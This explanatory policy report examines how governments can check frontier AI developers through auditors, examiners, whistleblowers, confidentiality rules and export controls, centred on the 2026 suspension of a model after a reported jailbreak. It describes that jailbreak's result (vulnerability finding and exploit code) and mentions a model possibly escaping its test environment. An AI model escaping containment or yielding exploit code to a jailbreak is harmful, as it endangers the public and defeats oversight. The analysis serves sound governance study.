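An outside auditor can examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to the model, internal records, staff and information about how the company uses its computers. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The auditors that companies have agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 may therefore find mistakes and broken procedures but miss deliberate deception. Financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, despite having had much longer to practise.

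Auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting there, and it risked losing both fees if it upset its client. It also sometimes audited systems it had helped design. AI developers also have a lot of control over their assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) account of its members' practices leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

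Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised SB 53, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that developers pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. It also proposes rotating auditors and capping the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap cannot be very low in a small industry, because an auditor whose only clients are six equally large developers would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

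AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. This could work well for accidents that lead to claims, but less well for espionage, because if a foreign agency copied a model and used it secretly, victims might never make a claim.

Auditors may hold back even when nobody pays them a fee. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a claim by safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement attacking Anthropic in November. He said that many safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. Hendrycks did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pressure on evaluators,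 who need a company's goodwill to see its next model.

#### Examiners inside the company

An examiner stationed at a company can see how it behaves between audits. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest US banks this way, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In *Send Them In*, Leicht wants outsiders to read an AI company's internal messages and logs and to question its executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test.

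Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes 10 to 12 examiners at an invented company. When they notice that a safety evaluation takes two weeks instead of the usual six, they ask why. Each quarter they also make their own estimate of the share of the company's research done by AI, and compare it with the figure the company files. A large gap means that at least one of the two figures is wrong. The story is fiction, so it illustrates the proposal but is not evidence that it would work.

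Examiners' access to information may matter more than whether they work on site. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that examiners mainly need broad rights to information, continuous attention to one company and deep knowledge of how it works. An examiner in Washington who can read every test record may learn more than one who works at the company's offices without that access.

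Examiners can come to see things the company's way. In 2009 a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Rotating the teams helps, although each new team has to learn the company from scratch. The staffing is affordable. Placing twelve examiners at each of six developers would take 72 people, and the US health department once had only 60 investigators for all the organisations under its health privacy rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

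#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a test that the company ran but left out of its report, and that an auditor might never think to ask about. But speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

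US law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Most protections for private employees cover only reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected them. California's SB 53 covers dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic ones. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

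Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could still leave out evaluators hired on contract, although a version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill covers contractors. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that the Grassley bill offers no financial reward, whereas someone whose tip leads to a large penalty for securities fraud can receive 10–30% of the money. Anthropic became a listed company in November, so an employee who showed that it had misled investors about safety might qualify for a securities fraud reward.

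Employees can also be mistaken or angry with their managers, and an honest warning may contain trade secrets. Federal trade-secrets law lets people reveal a secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. A new law could solve both problems by naming an office where employees may safely take such information and requiring examiners to check each tip before anyone acts on it.

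| Checker | What it detects best | Who pays | How the company can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Understated capabilities | Taxpayers | By controlling access to the next model |
| Outside auditor | Broken procedures and unsupported claims | Usually the developer | By choosing whom to hire again |
| Resident examiner | Changes in behaviour between reports | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Through familiarity and job offers |
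| Whistleblower | Hidden results and pressure on staff | Often the employee, in lost income | Through shares, contracts and fear of dismissal |

### The NSA as judge of its own standard

The government's own judgements need checking too. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. A badly designed NSA test could pass a dangerous model, and the developer, Congress and the public would have no way to find out. The October proposal argues that the country should base such decisions on verifiable evidence instead of faith in an institution.

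The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they do not need developers' money. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, so that a company could tell whether it qualifies.

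An extra assessor would take time out of a review that lasts 30 days at most. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. One candidate, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, is sponsored by the NSA, so it would find it awkward to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice, and it could show a classified report on its findings to Congress's intelligence committees.

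### Rules that keep a report secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allows anyone to ask a US federal agency for its records. One exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information it received from a company. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A list of the people who can copy a model's weights would almost certainly qualify for this exemption. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

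The FOIA exemption can hide too much if companies label every page confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes exempting developers' quarterly filings from FOIA but requiring public summaries of the parts on safety and human oversight, along with combined figures for the whole industry.

For the most sensitive material, the government can use classified channels, which are separate networks and guarded rooms. Readers need a security clearance, which officials grant after a background check, and a reason to see the particular document. These rules can exclude useful people, including many leading AI researchers who are foreign citizens and normally cannot get a clearance. A company engineer without a clearance could not read a classified test result, even if it described a flaw they had to fix. The agency could instead classify only the intelligence behind the test and give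 the engineer an unclassified description of the flaw.

A developer may worry more about its regulator using what it discloses than about spies stealing it. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 addresses this worry for companies that volunteer details of weaknesses in systems such as power grids. If the company acted in good faith, nobody may use its submission directly in a civil lawsuit without its consent, but officials may use the same facts if they learn them independently. The EU offers AI developers less reassurance, because its AI Office both receives their reports and enforces the rules.

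### If the agency leaks

Legal protections do not prevent hackers from stealing what companies disclose. In January 2024, hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical companies' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it still had to warn the companies. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, and criminals used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

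Suppose any database has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If one agency keeps the reports of six developers together, it has a 2% chance of losing them all. If the reports are kept in six separate databases with independent risks, the chance of losing at least one rises to 11%, but losing all six becomes extremely unlikely. Separate storage is better if the worst outcome is an adversary getting everything at once. Sending copies of one report to four agencies is worse for secrecy, since the chance that at least one loses it is about 8%.

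Officials can also check a record without taking a copy, by having a resident examiner read it on the company's premises. To check that the company has not altered the record first, officials could ask for a cryptographic hash of it on the day it is written and compare the hashes later. Anthropic has published such hashes for unpatched software flaws. An outside expert can vouch for a redacted document. Brundage and colleagues report that METR read the full version of an AI company's safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

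### Aviation and the dispute over immunity

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has received the reports since 1976.

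NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, but the protection does not cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. The reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, although growth in air traffic explains part of the rise. Denmark provides better evidence that protecting people encourages them to report. After it introduced confidential reporting without punishment in 2001, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

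Critics answer that protection can let companies escape responsibility, and there is evidence for this in aviation too. A separate FAA programme spares airlines a fine if they report a violation and stop it at once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying some of them for days with the consent of the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the agency then sought a fine of $10.2 million.

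The Danish controllers received protection as individuals, while Southwest sought it as a company. An individual who fears punishment may be the only person who knows about a mistake. A company has lawyers, decides how much to spend on safety and can report a problem just to avoid a fine. These differences are a reason to give AI companies' staff strong protection and the companies themselves much weaker protection.

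Kolt and colleagues would shield developers from liability that arises from their reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect developers from penalties for a truthful disclosure itself, but not for the conduct it reveals. Under the second rule, a regulator could not fine a developer for reporting the theft of its weights, but could still fine it for failing to protect them. This rule is difficult to apply when the report is the only evidence of poor security. Barring the regulator from using the report would in effect give the developer immunity, while allowing its use would give the developer a reason to keep quiet. An agency with its own examiners can promise more protection because it can find the evidence independently.

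Anonymity is much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could come from almost any of them. There are only about six frontier AI developers, so a few details can identify one. An anonymous report about the German wiki would have pointed to OpenAI as soon as anyone found the posts. There would also be too few reports to produce the statistics that make aviation reports useful, so officials would have to investigate each serious case.

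NASA's role would be easier to copy. AI staff could report near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone, and that body could warn other developers about the danger without naming the company. It could keep the name of the person who reported from the public and the regulator, but perhaps not from the employer. If only eight engineers worked on a training run, their manager could probably guess which of them wrote the report. The law would therefore have to protect that engineer from dismissal even if the manager guessed correctly.

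## What happens when disclosure leads to export controls and secrecy?

Confidentiality rules limit who may read a developer's disclosure, but not how officials act on it. In June 2026 a warning about one of Anthropic's models reached the US Treasury Secretary. A day later the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreigner use the model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

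### How an export control reaches a model

An export control requires a government licence before a sensitive item or technology may go to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, gets its authority over civilian goods with military uses from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as machines. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations count this as a "deemed export" to the country the person comes from. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas, but not citizens or permanent residents.

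BIS normally publishes its controls as rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that precedes most rules. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that BIS does not need their approval to send a letter (S&P Global, 2026).

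It is much less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. As Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some needed to repair a fault. A model's answers might also count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that could include working instructions for a cyberattack.

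Ordinary use of a model is the hardest activity for the government to treat as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if nobody transfers the code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce could answer that ordinary use still lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the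 source code from it.

### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block most hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Officials had already learned a good deal about the model from Anthropic. In the weeks before the launch, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic itself makes the stronger claim that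 it had explicit approval, Axios reported.

Relations were already poor after Anthropic refused, earlier in the year, to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a disclosure about the earlier Mythos model then made relations worse. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive access, but the company later told them it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request, but the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

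The new information came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. They told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

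At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

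Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and Commerce had never used it before, according to an export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Diversion to those services is a plausible worry for a model that can write attack software, but it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadian accountants and Anthropic's own staff.

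#### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

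Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to CAISI as the unit that does such evaluations. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The US official said CAISI and the NSA had told the company that its first changes were not good enough. Both accounts may be true of different moments in the talks. A published CAISI report could show which risk the government had found.

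#### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington for technical talks that lasted nearly three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

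As terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic therefore had to tell the government about misuse to keep its products on sale, although no federal law requires developers in general to do so.

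### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, and showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At their request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process.

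Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and the model went on general sale the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The government issued no is-informed letter and no public finding that the model was dangerous. OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The company was in daily technical talks with officials but could not see what officials were asking of Anthropic, so it could not tell whether both companies faced the same standard.

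### A voluntary system or a licence?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had made the argument in August for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. According to Conner, the steps together let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although no single step created a licensing regime.

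The administration responds that Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing requirement. Sacks said that officials imposed the controls on Anthropic "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once the company had fixed the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Officials did lift the controls, which makes them look more like an emergency measure than a standing requirement. OpenAI agreed to a request that it could legally have declined.

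Officials' other remarks weaken this answer. The day after the order, one official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer stays outside the order's process. Kessler heads the bureau that sends the letters, so a company that hears this from him will probably treat a request as a requirement.

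Conner's description therefore seems right only for the release of the large American developers' strongest cyber models. A company can still train such a model and have its own staff work on it without asking anyone. There is no public evidence of a refusal since July, but because the framework is unpublished, a refusal might not have become public.

Developers have less protection than a licence would give them, since a licence holder can normally rely on the licence until someone revokes it for a stated reason. Anthropic believed it had approval for Fable 5 but lost the model three days after launch. Lutnick later reserved the right to change the list of Mythos 5 users "at any time". In September he explained the government's renewed trust in Anthropic by saying, "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports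 that some AI executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation now call this improvised approach worse than anything Biden proposed.

#### The case for acting first

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's defence of the order. If a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and a jailbreak can spread in an afternoon, while a new rule takes months. Officials also cannot write detailed standards for abilities that no model has yet shown, and an order that explained the flaw would have taught attackers how to use it.

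These are good reasons to have an emergency power, and even critics of the June order accept that. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent law. But urgency explains only the first few days of the order. By 18 June, four House members from both parties were asking Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the flaw, and what would get the controls lifted (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The answer to the last question matters most to the company that has to repair the fault.

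Export control was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital's security team in Germany lost access to the model. The power may not survive a court challenge either. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, though a court may decline to rule on controls that no longer apply.

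### Will developers say less?

According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the government had already reviewed the model but disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. A developer could conclude that pre-release testing offers no protection, and perhaps also that telling officials about a jailbreak is dangerous.

Visible disclosure has increased so far. After the dispute, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for government tests. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. Other companies could see what had happened to a developer that, according to one source familiar with the government's thinking, showed a "lack of seriousness". Fear seems to work well in getting companies to provide what officials know to ask for, such as access to a forthcoming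 model.

It works less well for things only the developer knows. Suppose that reporting a flaw costs a company *a* days of lost sales, and that hiding it costs *b* days if officials find out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about lost sales will report the flaw if

a < p × b

In an invented example, a company goes offline for 19 days if it reports a flaw and for 57 if it hides one that is later discovered. It reports only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in three. If officials let companies that report promptly keep selling while they make repairs, so that reporting means only three days offline, even a 6% chance of discovery is enough to make the company report. Officials can therefore encourage honesty either by finding more flaws themselves or by going easier on companies that come forward.

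Amazon's call showed that a partner may find a flaw in a developer's model, which should make developers less confident that they can hide one. Such complaints also give companies a new way to harm competitors, since a company that gets a rival's best model taken off the market for three weeks could gain many customers. Jassy may not have had that aim, and Amazon stood to lose money on its investment. But officials should reproduce a company's result and try it on other companies' models before acting on its complaint.

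### What the public stopped hearing

In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Commerce had already removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation (The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*). The results of the July tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out, so the pause was not complete.

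Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its research helps American developers of models and tests (Senator Budd's office). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce to justify the block on reports and the removal of two of CAISI's leaders. He also complained that CAISI would not publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI (*Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026).

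One reasonable argument for the pause is that criminals may learn which model to steal or jailbreak from a report on which attacks an American model can complete. Such a report may also reveal how the government tests. The argument is weak for models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about six months further behind the frontier than the company's own figures did. Without such reports, customers and legislators must rely mostly on developers' own claims.

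In August the administration also declined to publish the framework for early access. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In *Locked Down*, Leicht regards moves like this as hurried rather than malicious, but sees control over AI policy passing from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, which are used to working in secret.

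A US request in September showed why foreign governments cared about the framework's terms. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing a model with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

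The American reasoning is partly persuasive, because until defenders have repaired the flaws a model can find, every additional group with access is another possible source of a leak. However, the request also has a drawback for the United States, since UK AISI may catch what American testers miss. The request did not permanently exclude UK AISI, which had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But when one government must finish testing before another may start and the launch date stays fixed, the second gets only the time that is left.

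### The precedent of encryption

Governments have controlled dangerous software before without hiding the rules. For decades, US export controls on encryption have used published thresholds such as key length, while the methods for assessing products stayed classified, as De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try:

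number of possible keys = 2^(length in bits)

In the 1990s, a company could count the bits in its product's encryption key to find out whether it needed an export licence. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The company did not learn how quickly the NSA could break a key of a given length, which was the sensitive information.

AI models have no number like key length, which an engineer chooses before writing the program. Developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and what they find depends on the testers' tools and patience. Training compute can be calculated beforehand but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. De Mooy would use a public measure of compute or capability only to tell developers whether to expect a review, and would base the judgement itself on classified tests.

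Officials could write such a screen for cyber capability in plain language. For example, a review could apply to any model that can take over a company network of 50 computers without human help in at least one of ten attempts. The government would keep the design of its own test network secret, but a developer could build a similar network and run its model on it to get a fair idea of the result. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the threshold's technical criteria in its control list, under the category it keeps for newly restricted technologies.

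A drawback of public thresholds is that companies can design products to fall just below them. American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weak 40-bit versions of their encryption software because those were easier to export, and this left honest users badly protected. An AI developer might likewise train a model to stop just short of a published cyber threshold. But a model that is slightly worse at breaking into networks would be a fairly welcome result, provided the weakness is real and doesn't disappear after the test.

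### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release and that some of the work has to be secret. De Mooy proposes testing the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The table gives the strongest available arguments for secrecy on each item, which are not De Mooy's own.

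| Question | What De Mooy would make public | Best argument for classifying it |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | Adversaries would learn which attacks the government fears most, and developers could aim just below the line |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, release by default at the end, and a fixed set of possible decisions | An extension would reveal that testers had found something serious |
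| Who decides who gets access? | The criteria for joining the approved list, which had roughly 100 organisations in August | Spies would know which organisations to break into to reach the model |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | A route of appeal, with written reasons going to the developer | The reasons could expose an intelligence source or a working attack |
| What will the public hear, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | With so few developers, even a total can identify a model, and a notice tells thieves where to find a dangerous one |

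A threshold is hard to keep secret because developers can ask whether a model is covered. A company that submitted several models of increasing ability would learn from the answers roughly where the threshold was, but a newcomer with one model would not. Classification would then hide the threshold mainly from smaller developers, Congress and the public. Officials have a better case for keeping the individual test tasks secret, because those must stay out of training data.

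The worry about extensions mostly disappears if the government announces the result of every review, long or short, on the same day of the cycle. Release by default is the more difficult part of De Mooy's proposal, because testers may discover something alarming on the 29th day. De Mooy would then let officials withhold the model, but only if they name the law that allows it and give their reasons. This rule would have done little to slow the June order, since Lutnick's letter named two laws, but it would also have required him to give the facts.

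The government could publish the criteria for access, so that a rural electricity company would know how to qualify, and keep the names of approved organisations confidential to protect them from spies. The main danger of keeping both secret is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party receiving an advanced model before an election while the other does not. An inspector general with access to the confidential list could catch this by comparing it with the public criteria.

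The case of Fable 5 is most relevant to the right to challenge a decision. Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. If Amazon's report was the main evidence, withholding the report protected very little, because Amazon had already told Anthropic its findings. The government may also have had secret intelligence, for instance about the unauthorised Chinese access mentioned in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). If so, officials could have shown it to Anthropic employees with security clearances.

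Public notice calls for the most caution when a model is unreleased. Nobody could have hidden the restriction on Fable 5, since its users noticed within minutes. But if officials ask a company to hold back a model the public doesn't know about, announcing it immediately would attract thieves. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish. The government could similarly tell Congress's intelligence committees at once and the public after a set delay. De Mooy would also require that an inspector general or Congress be told if the agencies stopped reporting, and would end the programme after repeated failures unless Congress renewed it.

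## Does disclosure slow an AI arms race or speed it up?

Fear of losing to China was one reason the US review window shrank from 90 days to 30. A company that stops to write reports and host testers may lose time to a rival that does neither. Disclosure can also change what competitors know about each other, and a developer that learns a rival is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. Game theorists have modelled this second effect, and their results don't support the common view that more information always makes a race safer.

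### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

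A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and has chosen safety s. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect

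s × (1 − e)

It can overtake instead by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then finishes first and succeeds with a probability of almost s − D, so it can expect about

s − D

The trailing team holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so it picks s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

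With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk drops to 50%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes no risk.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this race with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which nobody knows even that. They assume that a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

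| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can discover that they are nearly level, and then both cut corners. This happens more often than both teams being weak, so public knowledge doubles the risk in the second row. In the third row, public knowledge reduces the risk, because with little enmity even a modest lead makes the leader feel secure.

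The better score always wins in this model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker side win sometimes. If one state's score is higher than the other's by G, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × G))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. With a gap of 0.2, the leading state wins 60% of the time if m is 2 and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it has less reason to do so.

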